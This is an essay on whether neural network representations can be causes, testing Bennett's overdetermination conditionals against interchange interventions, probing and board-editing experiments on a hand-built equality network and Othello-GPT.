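The circuit this network implements takes only 0s and 1s, so those are its ordinary inputs. On these inputs, s and t are each 0 or 1, and the output is 0.01 when exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise.

Take the input (1, 0, 0, 0). The first pair of units has the pattern (1, 0), which realises "the first two inputs differ". The second pair has (0, 0), so s = 1, t = 0 and y = 0.01. The network correctly answers that the relations don't match. Now keep the input and the second pair of units as they are and change only the first pair:

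| First pair of units | "The first two inputs differ" (R) | The pattern (1, 0) (A) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the actual run | Present | Present | 0.01 |
| (0, 1) | Present | Absent | 0.01 |
| (0, 0) | Absent | Absent | 0 |
| No such pattern | Absent | Present | None |

The first pair takes the pattern (0, 1) on the input (0, 1, 0, 0). Replacing (1, 0) with this pattern is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the value it takes on another input and then continues the computation. The representation is still present, the original pattern is gone and the output is unchanged, so R-without-A is non-vacuously true.

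For A to occur without R, the first pair would have to be (1, 0) without realising "differ". This is impossible because f always maps (1, 0) to "differ". The conditional is therefore vacuous, so by Bennett's condition the representation and the pattern do not overdetermine the output.

The run with (0, 0) removes the representation and the pattern together, so it tests neither conditional, but it does show that the first pair made a difference. Bennett's argument assumes that a mental cause is sufficient for its effect, which *Overdetermination, Causal Exclusion, and the Insufficiency of Mental Causation* disputes. We can check the corresponding assumption in this network by using this run and the swap. As long as t = 0, either realiser of "differ" yields 0.01, so the representation is sufficient in the circumstances, and the output falls to 0 without it.

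*Causal Abstraction* cites an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo that has the same structure. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It would still have pecked if the target had been red without being crimson, but the target could not have been crimson without being red. Calling crimson the cause wrongly suggests that the bird would not have pecked at a scarlet target, so Yablo prefers causes that are proportional to their effects, neither too specific nor too general. By the same reasoning, "the first two inputs differ" is a better cause of the output than "the first pair is (1, 0)". But Bennett's test doesn't include proportionality, which is a further premise about which causes to cite.

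### Replacing one realiser with another

The swap seems to break Bennett's ban on replacements, since (0, 1) is surely a similar event to (1, 0). The ban also seems hard to obey in any network, because a unit always has some value. Even setting both units to zero replaces the original event with another, because (0, 0) realises "the first two inputs are the same".

The "if" part of R-without-A requires a replacement, since the representation can't occur without a realiser. If the ban on replacements applied strictly, no situation would qualify and the conditional would be vacuous, which would amount to denying that "differ" has more than one realiser. It seems better to lift the ban for this conditional and accept that it then shows less. An opponent can say that (1, 0) produced the output in the original run and (0, 1) produced it after the swap, just as a substitute soldier might have fired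 the fatal shot. On that view, either pattern can produce the output, and the representation is only our name for the pair.

Difference-making is the natural answer to this opponent, but it depends on which alternatives count as closest. The representation makes a difference, since the output is 0.01 with it and 0 without it. Whether the pattern (1, 0) also makes a difference depends on what would have replaced it. If the first pair had not been (1, 0), it might have been (0, 0), which changes the output, or (0, 1), which does not. Moving to (0, 0) alters one unit and requires changing one input, whereas moving to (0, 1) alters two of each. By that count (0, 0) is closer, so the pattern makes a difference too and both candidates qualify as causes. The representation is the only cause only if a situation with the same representation counts as closer, even though more of the numbers change.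 That standard may be reasonable for some purposes, but it favours the representation from the start.

Conditional irrelevance avoids the problem because it covers every realiser, not just the closest. On ordinary inputs, "differ" has two realisers, both with s = 1, and the later layers receive only s from the first pair, so the condition holds exactly. But this result depends on the range of inputs. With the input (200, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ and the output should be 0, but it is 0.01 because 200 is more than 199 times 1.

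The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* shows that the condition also depends on how finely one describes the behaviour. Its inputs are three shapes, each coded as a pair of randomly chosen numbers. There are six ordered pairs of different shapes, so "the first two shapes differ" has up to six realisers. When the last two shapes are the same, the output formula reduces to ε|a − b|, where |a − b| is the distance between the codes for the first two. That distance generally varies with the shapes, so swapping realisers can change the exact output without changing the answer. R-without-A can therefore hold for the answer but not for the exact output. The paper's accompanying code tests all 81² = 6,561 ways to run the network on one of the 81 possible inputs with a value from another, and the network's answer matches the simple algorithm's in every case.

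A different representation in the same two units gives a different result. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair is (0, 0), the representation is "the first two inputs are the same" and the output is again 0.01. A-without-R is vacuous, as before. But ordinary inputs produce no other pattern that realises "same", so there is nothing to swap in. If the readout map is defined only for patterns that inputs produce, as it is in *Causal Abstraction*, then R-without-A is vacuous too. So both halves of the test can fail for "same", while only one fails for "differ".

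### Three meanings of "the activations"

So far A has been one exact activation pattern, a. In any network with a fixed readout map f, A = a guarantees that f(A) = f(a), so A cannot occur without R and the A-without-R counterfactual is vacuous. Anyone who accepts Bennett's condition can therefore rule out overdetermination without an experiment, and so no longer faces the network version of the exclusion problem.

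This result holds for any function of the activations, including one that sorts activation patterns by whether the seventh decimal place of their sum is odd. The network may not use that property at all, but by Bennett's test the property still wouldn't overdetermine the output. Avoiding overdetermination is therefore not evidence that a readout map has found something real.

"The activations" might instead mean the set of all realisers. The relevant event is then that the first pair is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). *Causal Abstraction* describes how to construct such an event by a value merge, which collapses several values of a variable into one. This reading also fits Shea's picture of a vehicle as a set of points. It also means that neither the activations nor the representation can occur without the other, so both conditionals are vacuous, as they are for Suzy's throw and the throw that her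 mother saw.

This doesn't prove that the representation and the set are the same thing. Identity makes both conditionals vacuous, but they could also be vacuous if the two were distinct and could never occur apart. Having three sides and having three angles always go together in a closed figure with straight sides, but some philosophers count them as two properties. Someone who thinks that a representation is likewise distinct from membership in the set needs another argument, because no intervention could separate them.

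The remaining option is to compare the representation with the remainder, which is what is left of an activation pattern once the part that fixes the representation is set aside. Write M for the remainder and describe each pattern by two coordinates:

A ↔ (R, M)

If these coordinates can vary independently, neither half of the test is vacuous when M takes the place of A. They can't vary independently within the first pair of units. When the pair represents "differ", the remaining fact is which of the two units is active. Neither unit is active for "same", so we can't remove the representation and keep that fact. If the activation pattern is the whole first layer, the first pair of units fixes whether the first two inputs differ, and the second pair can serve as the remainder.

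### A two-by-two design

The remainder on the input (1, 0, 0, 0) is (0, 0). Changing the representation, the remainder, both or neither gives four runs:

| | Second pair stays (0, 0): M kept | Second pair becomes (1, 0): M changed |
|---|---|---|
| First pair stays (1, 0): R kept | 0.01 | 0 |
| First pair becomes (0, 0): R removed | 0 | 0.01 |

Each combination occurs on some ordinary input, so all four cells have a value. The output is 0 when the representation occurs without the original remainder, and also when the original remainder occurs without the representation. Both conditionals are therefore false, and neither is vacuous.

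The arithmetic does not support the conclusion that the representation and the remainder produced the output together, because the second pair contributed only two zeros in the actual run. When (1, 0) replaces them, the sum inside the output unit falls from 0.01 to −1.98, so the new pattern prevents a positive output that the first pair would otherwise have produced. The original zeros contributed only by not preventing the output, as the bullet-proof glass did by staying down. They can count as a cause if causation is dependence, but not if it is production, which, as Bennett points out, rules out causation by omission.

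Bennett's conditionals use the two cells in which one candidate changes and the other stays the same. The cell in which both change is still worth filling, because it helps to check whether the candidates were causes at all. In the firing-squad pattern, the behaviour occurs in three cells and disappears only when both candidates are missing. If it occurs in all four, both conditionals are true, but perhaps only because neither candidate mattered. Even then, one has to check what replaced the candidates, because the replacements may produce the same behaviour for a new reason. In the table above, the output returns to 0.01 when both pairs change because the second pair now differs and the first does not.

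The remainder need not be a group of units. In another example from *Causal Abstraction*, a network outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Its two hidden units store the inputs in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. Let R be "the first input is 1" and let the remainder be the value of the second input.

| Inputs | Hidden units (rounded) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the actual run | (1.28, 0.60) | 1 |
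| (1, 0), R kept and M changed | (0.94, −0.34) | 0 |
| (0, 1), R removed and M kept | (0.34, 0.94) | 0 |
| (0, 0), R removed and M changed | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both hidden units change in every row, so swapping either one alone would disturb both the representation and the remainder. A researcher has to rotate the pattern back by 20 degrees, change one coordinate, and rotate it forward again. *Causal Abstraction* calls the general version of this procedure a distributed interchange intervention. It replaces the chosen coordinate with its value from another input and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. Here both conditionals are false, as in the equality network, but the output stays at 0 when both inputs change. This case is much closer to the two people pushing the car.

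Trained networks usually need such a change of coordinates. Geiger and colleagues report that for a network trained on the equality task, no grouping of individual units matched the simple algorithm, but rotating a hidden layer revealed it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) adds that the networks' representations of whether each pair is equal do not decompose into representations of the individual objects. Testing one of these representations while holding the rest fixed also requires making sure that the rest stayed the same. Yetman suggests a check that would help, which is to see whether a probe for one feature still works after an intervention on the representation of another.

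Rotating the layer leaves open which remainder to use, and the choice can reverse the result. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the equality task. Instead of storing whether each pair matches, it stores whether the first pair matches and whether the two relations agree. Since one can recover either circuit's state from the other's, both descriptions are complete. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the relations disagree. Suppose we treat that disagreement as the remainder:

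- Keep the representation and make the relations agree. Both pairs now differ, as on (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 0.
- Keep the disagreement and remove the representation. The first pair now matches and the second differs, as on (0, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 0.01.

The conditional that keeps the representation is false and the one that keeps the remainder is true, so the behaviour now appears to follow the remainder. The four runs are the same as before, only rearranged. The new result is hardly surprising, because the output simply indicates whether the relations agree. The second pair of units is a better remainder in this network, since it depends only on the last two inputs and so doesn't already contain information about the first two. A two-by-two design needs a reason like this for its choice of coordinates.

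Using the remainder also changes the question. The exclusion problem arises because the whole activation pattern is sufficient for the output, and the remainder alone is not. Even a clear result about the representation and the remainder would therefore leave open whether the whole pattern leaves the representation without a causal role. For the whole pattern, the antecedent of A-without-R is possible only if the same activations could have realised a different representation, or none.

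## Can the activations occur without the representation?

The A-without-R conditional was vacuous in the hand-built network because the readout map took only the activation pattern as its input. On many theories of representation, the map needs more than that. Harding and Yetman both hold that a state represents something only if the system uses it, so the weights of the later layers, the numbers by which those layers multiply the values they receive, also matter. On other theories, so do the network's training and its connections to the outside world. Write W for the weights of the later layers and H for the training history and surroundings. Then:

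R = f(A, W, H)  and  B = g(A, W)

The second equation leaves out H because a network computes its output from activations and weights alone, wherever they came from. It assumes that A includes enough units to determine the output, or that the remaining units keep their values.

Suppose that f ignores both W and H. A researcher might define "representing D3 as empty" as having activations for which a particular probe outputs "empty". The conditional is then vacuous, as before. On this definition, a spreadsheet containing the same 512 numbers would also represent D3 as empty. Neither Harding nor Yetman would accept such a definition, since nothing in the spreadsheet uses the numbers.

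### Bennett's argument from background conditions

If the representation also depends on the later layers, the same activations could occur without it, and the conditional is no longer vacuous. Bennett's example of the hot stove covers a similar situation. The nerve fibres could fire without pain, Bennett points out, if they had different connections or were in a petri dish. She argues that the hand would then not pull away:

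1. The firing guarantees pain only under certain physical conditions, such as the fibres' connections to the rest of the body.
2. The firing moves the hand only under certain physical conditions, which also include those connections.
3. The two sets of conditions are basically the same.
4. If the fibres had fired without pain, a condition for pain would have been missing, and therefore so would a condition for moving the hand.
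5. The hand would therefore not have jerked back, or at least might not have.

Bennett needs only the claim that the hand might not have jerked back. On Lewis's rule, if the hand stays still in even one of the closest worlds, it is false that it would have jerked back. The argument does assume that nothing else would have moved the hand, because an event can still happen when one of its possible causes fails.

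The third step is the controversial one. Aimar objects that Bennett never explains in what sense the conditions "must" hold for the firing to move the hand. The same cause can produce the same type of effect under different conditions, so the conditions are not strictly necessary, even given the laws of nature.

It would be enough for Bennett if the conditions for moving the hand guaranteed the conditions for pain, even if the two were not identical. Keaton and Polger argue that the conditions under which a realiser causes its effect are not the same as those under which it suffices for the mental state, and do not guarantee them either.

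### Rewiring the later layers

The equivalent test for a network is to keep the activations, change the later layers that take them as input, and see whether the behaviour persists. Changing a later layer can't alter the activations in an earlier one, because this kind of network computes in one direction.

Take the hand-built network on the input (1, 0, 0, 0) again. The first pair of units has the pattern (1, 0), the next layer uses the sum h₁ + h₂, and the output is 0.01. Suppose that what a pattern represents depends on which other patterns the later layers treat in the same way. Then (1, 0) represents "differ" because they treat it like (0, 1) and unlike (0, 0). The table shows what happens if the next layer uses something else in place of the sum:

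| What the next layer uses | Patterns it treats like (1, 0) | "Differ" (R) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂, the actual network | (0, 1) | Present | 0.01 |
| Nothing from this pair | (0, 1) and (0, 0) | Absent | 0 |
| h₂ only | (0, 0) | Absent | 0 |
| h₁ only | None | Disputable | 0.01 |
| 1 − h₂ | (0, 0) | Absent | 0.01 |

Disconnecting the pair altogether is like putting the fibres in a petri dish, and Bennett's argument fully applies. The same connections gave the pattern both its content and its effect, so removing them removes both.

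Her argument fails for the network that uses 1 − h₂. Its later layers treat (1, 0) as they treat (0, 0), the pattern that used to realise "same", so (1, 0) no longer represents "differ", even though the output is still 0.01. The effect of (1, 0) on this input depends only on what the later layers do with (1, 0), but what it represents also depends on what they would do with other patterns. The conditions for (1, 0) to have this effect are therefore different from the conditions for it to represent "differ", as Keaton and Polger say is the case for minds.

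The network that uses only h₁ is simpler, but it may not be a counterexample. Although the deleted connections from h₂ contributed nothing to the output on this input, where h₂ is 0, (1, 0) now indicates that the first input is larger than the second. Someone could say that this is just a more specific way of representing that they differ.

Whether the conditional is true depends on which change counts as the smallest. Keeping only h₁ or only h₂ requires deleting three connections, while switching to 1 − h₂ requires altering more. If both deletions remove the representation, they tie, and the output might not occur. If only the deletion that leaves h₂ removes the representation, the output would not occur. The conditional is false in both cases, as Bennett concludes, but because of the number of connections rather than her third step. In a larger network, the change that alters the fewest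 connections could leave the output the same, particularly if many of the connections that give a pattern its content carry no signal on the input in question.

On the stricter view of sufficient causes, the cause of the network's output is the activations together with the later weights. If these determine what the activations represent, the conditional is again vacuous. Both versions of Bennett's argument assume that whatever is enough to produce the output is also enough, or nearly enough, to determine what the activations represent.

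### Two dogs and two boards

Aimar describes a case that challenges this assumption. Bill is afraid of dogs and closes his eyes whenever he sees one. A dog called Pong stands in front of him and hides another dog, Ping, directly behind it. Bill thinks "that dog scares me" and closes his eyes. Aimar assumes externalism, the view that the content of some thoughts depends on things outside the thinker's head. On that view, Bill could not have had this thought without Pong, because the thought is about Pong.

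If Pong had not been there and everything else had been the same, Bill would have seen Ping. Aimar thinks it plausible that the same neural process would have occurred, this time carrying a thought about Ping, and Bill would still have closed his eyes. So the neural process depends on Pong's presence to realise the original thought, but not to close Bill's eyes.

Two different dogs might not produce exactly the same neural process, but with a network we can make the match exact. Suppose that two games of Othello have gone through the same twenty moves. A clerk types the moves from the first game into Othello-GPT, but would have typed the moves from the second if the first had not been played. Either way, the network receives the same symbols, so its activations are identical and it gives the move D3 the same probability.

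If content depends on where the moves came from, the same activations represent D3 as empty on the first board in one case and on the second board in the other. The original activations could therefore have occurred without the original representation, and the prediction would have been the same, so A-without-R is non-vacuously true.

Enlarging the physical cause does not help. To guarantee a thought about Pong, the cause would have to include Pong. But once the neural process is under way, a complete list of what it needs to close Bill's eyes does not have to include Pong. Similarly, the activations and weights guarantee the prediction of D3 without determining which board it is about. One could make the conditional vacuous by adding the board to the cause, but the board would only fix the content, since it does nothing further to produce the output.

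Bennett's ban on replacements suggests a better reply. The alternative situation replaces Bill's thought about Pong with a very similar thought about Ping. In both cases Bill thinks that a dog in front of him is frightening, and this more general thought more plausibly caused him to close his eyes, since any dog would have had the same effect. Similarly, Othello-GPT represents D3 as empty in both runs, on whichever board the moves describe. The two-board case shows that the network could have made the same prediction without representing that particular board, but not what would have happened if it hadn't represented D3 as empty on any board.

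### Content that depends on training

A theory that ties content to training history allows a case with no replacement. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the internal states of a language model trained only on text could be about anything outside text. They propose two conditions:

- The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain of causes.
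- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

Their simplest examples come from fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful or accurate. If training rewards true answers, the states that survive are those that carry information useful for giving true answers. They argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can be enough without fine-tuning in some formal domains, such as board games. A network that learns to predict legal moves may develop states that track the board because doing so improves its predictions.

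A random-number generator could, by luck, produce exactly the weights of Othello-GPT. Training would not have selected any of this network's states for the information they carry, so by the second condition they would represent nothing. Given the same moves, the network would still compute the same activations and predict D3. A-without-R is therefore still true, and this time no similar representation replaces the missing one.

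In the equations at the start of this section, H can change what the activations represent, but it does not appear in B = g(A, W). So if changing H alone can remove the representation, it does so without changing the output.

The test concerns the closest situations in which the activations occur without the representation, and the lucky network is a very remote one. On some theories, content requires both a suitable history and continuing use by the later layers, so changing either would remove the representation. By Lewis's standards, a small change to the weights just before the output departs much less from what happened than a different history that somehow produced the same weights. The rewiring test is therefore the relevant one for these theories. If content depends on history and not on current use, rewiring leaves the representation in place, and only a different past can remove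 it.

### Changing the past without backtracking

Bennett's ban on backtracking rules out arguing that if Othello-GPT had not represented D3 as empty, its training must have been different, so its weights, activations and prediction would have been different too. When content depends on the later layers, we can easily obey the ban by leaving the training as it was and editing the connections after the activation pattern has formed.

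When the content of activations depends on training, supposing that they occur without that content means supposing a different past. The ban on changing the past then has to allow us to change whatever gave the activations their content, while still requiring us to keep what training did to the weights.

Suppose that Othello-GPT's training games came from a club that labels the board's squares from one corner, while another club labels them from the opposite corner. The second club's D3 is then the first club's E6. Othello's starting position looks the same after a half-turn, so the same lists of moves are legal in both clubs. If the second club had supplied identical lists, the same training procedure would have produced the same weights. On a theory that content depends on the boards the training games were played on, the same activations would then have represented a different square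 as empty. This changes the past but not the network, so it respects the ban in the amended sense, although it still replaces one representation with another.

In *Excluding the Problem*, Hallman (2016) defends the ban against two cases from the philosopher Chiwook Won. In the first, Billy and Sally both throw rocks that break a bottle. If Billy had missed, a bystander would have blocked Sally's accurate throw to spare Billy's feelings, and the bottle would have survived. In the second, two sergeants shout "Advance" at the same moment and the soldiers advance. If only one had shouted, a major would have ordered a retreat, so both of Bennett's conditionals are false.

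Hallman replies that Won's cases depend on backtracking. On Hallman's reading, the test checks whether two causes are independent, so we should delete one and add nothing in its place. But Charlie would have acted because Billy missed, and the major would have acted because only one sergeant shouted. In both cases we reason forwards from the missing event to its consequences, which a ban on backtracking allows. Hallman needs a stronger rule that keeps bystanders from reacting.

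Keeping everything else fixed would also change the result for A-without-R. If content depends entirely on physical facts, we cannot remove the representation without changing some of those facts, so the conditional would always be vacuous. Hallman takes vacuity to be Bennett's preferred solution, but in *Exclusion Again* Bennett lets the fibres' surroundings change, as the petri dish example shows.

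### What the conditional shows about content as a cause

An experiment that tests the activations without the representation (A-without-R) is worthwhile only if content depends at least partly on the later layers. If content depends on the activations alone, they cannot occur without the representation, so there is nothing to test. If it depends on history or surroundings and not on the later layers, the activations can occur without the representation, but we already know that the output will stay the same. Rewiring the later layers can preserve the output or eliminate it, as the hand-built network shows. If the output survives, the activations did not need that particular content to produce it. If it disappears, we still have to check whether the rewiring removed anything besides the representation.

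If history or surroundings fix the content, the exclusion problem becomes harder to answer. Suppose that another realiser of the same representation would also have led to the prediction of D3. Then both of Bennett's conditionals are non-vacuously true, and the representation and the activations meet her condition for overdetermination. A defender of this kind of content can't use Bennett's argument against exclusion. They are in much the same position as the property dualist, because the content could vary while everything inside the network stayed the same, just as the dualist holds that the mental could vary while everything physical stayed the same.

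This does not prove that the prediction is overdetermined, because the content may not have caused it at all. The two boards make that look likely for the part of the content that specifies which board is involved. But A-without-R shows only that the content makes no further difference once we hold the activations and weights fixed. The content may still make a difference when the activations vary. If Othello-GPT had represented D3 as occupied, it would most likely have been because it had received different moves, and then its activations and prediction would have been different too. Someone who thinks of causes as difference-makers could therefore accept the result and still count the content as a cause.

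Content could also matter during training. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, states survive training because they carry useful information. If so, that information helps explain why the network acquired later layers that turn this activation pattern into a prediction of D3. The information would then be a cause of the weights and would not compete with the activations to explain a single prediction. But the same exclusion problem arises earlier, during training, because the network's numbers and the training data were also sufficient to cause every weight update.

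Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that a good theory of content for neural networks should help us predict the effects of intervening on internal states. A difference in content that comes only from history or surroundings cannot help with such predictions, because two networks with the same activations and weights respond identically to every intervention. Anyone who wants content to explain individual outputs therefore has a reason to tie it, at least partly, to how the later layers use the activations. History could still decide between contents that fit this use equally well, such as the two squares that the two clubs call D3.

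## Carrying out the test by intervening on a network

Researchers can edit a network's activations in the middle of a run and see what the network does next. An edit that keeps the representation and changes the rest of the pattern tests R-without-A directly. No such edit can test A-without-R, which needs rewired later layers or a different history. But an edit that changes the representation and keeps the remainder, M, tests a substitute, M-without-R, the claim that the behaviour would still have occurred if the remainder had occurred without the representation. None of the researchers whose experiments appear below set out to run Bennett's test.

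### The two procedures

Both procedures use two inputs. The base input is the one whose output we want to explain, and the source input supplies replacement values. Let h be the activation pattern on the base input and h′ the pattern on the source input. Suppose that a single direction w carries the representation, where w is a list of numbers as long as the pattern, scaled to have length 1. Multiplying the matching entries of w and h and adding the results gives w·h, which measures how far the pattern extends along w. The remainder is whatever is left:

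M = h − (w·h)w

To vary the representation and hold the remainder:

1. Choose a source input on which the network represents something different.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record h and h′.
3. Run the base input again, and at the chosen layer replace h with h + (w·h′ − w·h)w.
4. Let the later layers finish, and check whether the original behaviour still occurs. If it does, M-without-R is true.

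To vary the remainder and hold the representation, exchange the two inputs:

1. Choose a source input with a clearly different remainder.
2. Run the network on it, and at the chosen layer replace h′ with h′ + (w·h − w·h′)w.
3. Let the later layers finish, and check whether the base input's behaviour occurs. If it does, R-without-A is true, at least for this new realiser.

With two units and w = (0.6, 0.8), the arithmetic looks like this:

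| | Pattern | Amount along w | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1.44, −1.08) |
| Source input | (1, 4) | 3.8 | (−1.28, 0.96) |
| Representation changed, remainder held | (3.72, 1.96) | 3.8 | (1.44, −1.08) |
| Representation held, remainder changed | (0.28, 3.04) | 2.6 | (−1.28, 0.96) |

A representation often needs several directions. If r₁ to rₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the part of h that lies in their subspace is

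Ph = (r₁·h)r₁ + … + (rₖ·h)rₖ

The two edited patterns are then h − Ph + Ph′ and h′ − Ph′ + Ph.

A linear probe is one way to find the subspace. *Causal Abstraction* divides a layer into the directions that a probe's weights span and the directions that make no difference to its scores. The probe's classification of an Othello square depends only on the differences between its three scores, so two dimensions are enough for one square, and 128 of Othello-GPT's 512 are enough for the whole board. Distributed alignment search instead learns a rotation of the layer, adjusting it until swapping a coordinate changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. Because this search uses the network's outputs to choose the subspace, the result needs checking on inputs not used in the search. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the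 algorithm give the same output.

Statisticians divide causal effects in a similar way when they study mediation, in which one variable affects another through a third. *Causal Abstraction* defines the indirect effect of changing an input as the effect of keeping the base input but giving the mediator its source value. The direct effect is the effect of using the source input but holding the mediator at its base value. If the mediator is the representation, the first procedure measures an indirect effect and the second a direct one. A conditional in Bennett's test is true when the behaviour persists, so a small effect supports it. Researchers usually look for large effects. A large indirect effect shows that M-without-R is false, but it does not settle whether R-without-A is true.

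If the edited units are a whole layer at every position, replacing all of them with the source's values produces the source's output. One can then test R-without-A without editing anything, by finding two inputs that give the network the same representation. In Othello, for example, different orders of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move. If the network represents that board both times and predicts D3 both times, the prediction has stayed the same while the realiser changed. This doesn't show that the representation had any effect, since the network might have computed the legal moves in some other way.

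Causal scrubbing, which *Causal Abstraction* also describes, applies this idea throughout a network. A researcher proposes which high-level variable each part of the network carries, replaces that part's activations with activations from random inputs that give the variable the same value, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. This is the established method closest to the R-without-A half of Bennett's test. It also randomises the connections that the proposed explanation treats as irrelevant, so performance could drop because the realiser mattered or because one of those connections did.

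### Swapping, erasing and adding

Researchers change a representation by interchange intervention, by erasing features or by adding vectors, and each kind of edit corresponds to a different supposition.

| Edit | New pattern | What it supposes |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | h + (w·h′ − w·h)w | The network represented what it represents on the source input, and the remainder stayed the same. |
| Interchange with the inputs exchanged | h′ + (w·h − w·h′)w | The network represented what it does on the base input, with a different remainder. |
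| Erasure | h − (w·h)w | The pattern had no extent along w, and the remainder stayed the same. |
| Addition | h + αw | The pattern extended further along w by a fixed amount α. |

An interchange uses a value that the network actually produces, which makes it easier to say what the edited state represents. But Harding points out that this relies on the network having represented the source input correctly. If a researcher swaps in activations from a sentence with a noun in some position, and the network had represented that noun as a verb, the swap inserts a representation of a verb. The test therefore supposes that the network represents the property as it did for the source input, which may not be the correct way. Harding also doubts that researchers can often find two natural inputs that differ in only one property. Swapping a single coordinate avoids the need for such a pair, but only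 if the coordinate encodes just that property.

Erasure seems to fit Bennett's ban on replacements because it removes the representation without choosing another, but zero can itself be meaningful. In the hand-built equality network, for example, it stands for "same". Researchers therefore sometimes use the average value along w instead. One erasure may also leave the feature readable along another direction, so iterative null space projection trains a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what is left until linear probes no longer work. Harding notes that a nonlinear probe can still recover the feature afterwards. If the later layers can do the same, the representation may still be there, and the behaviour's survival would be weak evidence about M-without-R.

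Addition shifts the representation without setting it to a particular value. If two inputs start at −1 and 3 along w, adding 2 moves them to 1 and 5, and perhaps only one of those values ordinarily occurs. *Causal Abstraction* raises a more serious problem. A direction might have the same value on every input, so an interchange along it would never change anything, but adding a large vector along it could still change the output. Addition can therefore show that a direction is useful for controlling a network without showing that the network uses it on ordinary inputs.

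### Checking what an edit changed

A large enough disturbance will change the behaviour of almost any network, so researchers repeat an edit with random directions. The random edit has to move the pattern as far as the real one does, which for an interchange along w is a distance of |w·h′ − w·h|. When the edit is an erasure, matching only the number of dimensions is a weaker control. A random subspace with k of a layer's n dimensions contains, on average, only k/n of a pattern's squared length. With 8 dimensions out of 5,120, this is less than 0.2 per cent, whereas a subspace chosen because the network uses it may contain far more. The random erasure might then have no effect because it removed so little.

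Harding's control condition concerns the remainder. Suppose that BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, has to complete "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher removes the information that the subject is singular, and BERT becomes indifferent between the two verbs. That looks like evidence that BERT used this information, but the edit might also have scrambled BERT's representation of how the sentence fits together. To rule this out, Harding requires that probes for every other property Y give nearly the same predictions before and after the edit. If g is such a probe and a(h) is the edited pattern, the condition is

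D(g(h) ‖ g(a(h))) ≈ 0

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities departs from another. The condition has to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way the later layers read Y.

For a linear probe, we can calculate how far an interchange along w will disturb another property. If the second property's score is v·h, the edit changes that score by

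(w·h′ − w·h)(v·w)

This is zero only if v and w are perpendicular or the edit does nothing. A network may not store its features along perpendicular directions, and it cannot if it has more features than dimensions. Harding therefore treats the condition as an ideal. She suggests training several probes for each of many properties, comparing any disturbance with that caused by random edits of the same size, and penalising changes in the other probes' predictions when choosing edits. Probes take little compute to train once the activations are available, so checking properties that turn out not to matter wastes little.

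The control condition is reversed for R-without-A. The probe for R should give the same predictions as before, and the probes for other properties should give different ones. If everything else barely changes, the supposedly new realiser is almost the same as the old one, and we would expect the behaviour to survive.

The researcher also needs to check that the edited state still decodes as intended. A probe used to choose the edit will naturally indicate success, so a second probe, trained separately or applied to a later layer, gives better evidence. Harding also expects the output to change in a way that fits the property. If BERT originally gave "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent, removing information about the subject's number should bring the two probabilities closer together. A switch to 99 per cent "was" would suggest that the edit had changed something else.

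### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The experiments on Othello-GPT used a demanding version of that last check, because the rules of the game determine exactly how the output should change. *Emergent World Representations* describes training the network on 20 million random legal games. Its most probable move was then illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test whether the network had memorised sequences, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. That copy's error rate on all games was still 0.02 per cent.

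They then trained a nonlinear probe to read the board and used it to edit one square at a time. To change a square from "white" to "black", they used the probe's score for that square to choose small changes to the activations, and repeated them until the reading flipped. They edited only the latest position in the sequence of moves, but they had to do so at several layers, because later layers take in information from earlier positions, which the edits left unchanged. In one example, they flipped a disc at the fifth layer, but the probe at the sixth read it as its original colour again. The reversals stopped after further edits. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the network's internal state to scratch paper that several layers both write on and read from. Controlling the board can require edits at several layers, even when a probe can read it from one. In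 Bennett's test, A therefore has to include every place where the edits occur.

The main experiment used 1,000 edited boards that legal play could reach and 1,000 that it could not. Othello-GPT learns to give every legal move the same probability, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, so the experimenters compared its most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board. If there were seven legal moves, they took the top seven predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* repeated the experiment by simply adding directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty".

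| Edit | Errors per board without the edit | Errors per board with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards (nonlinear probe) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards (nonlinear probe) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc (adding a direction) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Make an occupied square empty (adding a direction) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

More than 95 per cent of the errors disappeared in every row. The unreachable boards are especially informative because they could not have appeared in the training data, although the edits may put the network into states that ordinary inputs never produce.

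*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe may itself compute the board from information about the moves, even if the network never does. The later experiment largely resolves this concern because its linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6 per cent accurate, and a linear probe can do much less computation of its own.

Suppose flipping one disc makes D3 illegal. The edit changes the representation of that disc and leaves those of the other squares roughly unchanged, and the network stops predicting D3, so M-without-R is false for this prediction. The network should still predict a move that is legal both before and after the flip, and for that prediction M-without-R is true. The same edit can therefore give different results for different moves, and an average error rate combines them.

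These experiments compare the edited network with the unedited one, not with a network given a random edit of the same size. The lack of that control matters less here than it would elsewhere, because a random edit would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of one particular board. The precision of the result also suggests that the edits mostly preserved the other 63 squares, since errors there would have shown up as wrong moves.

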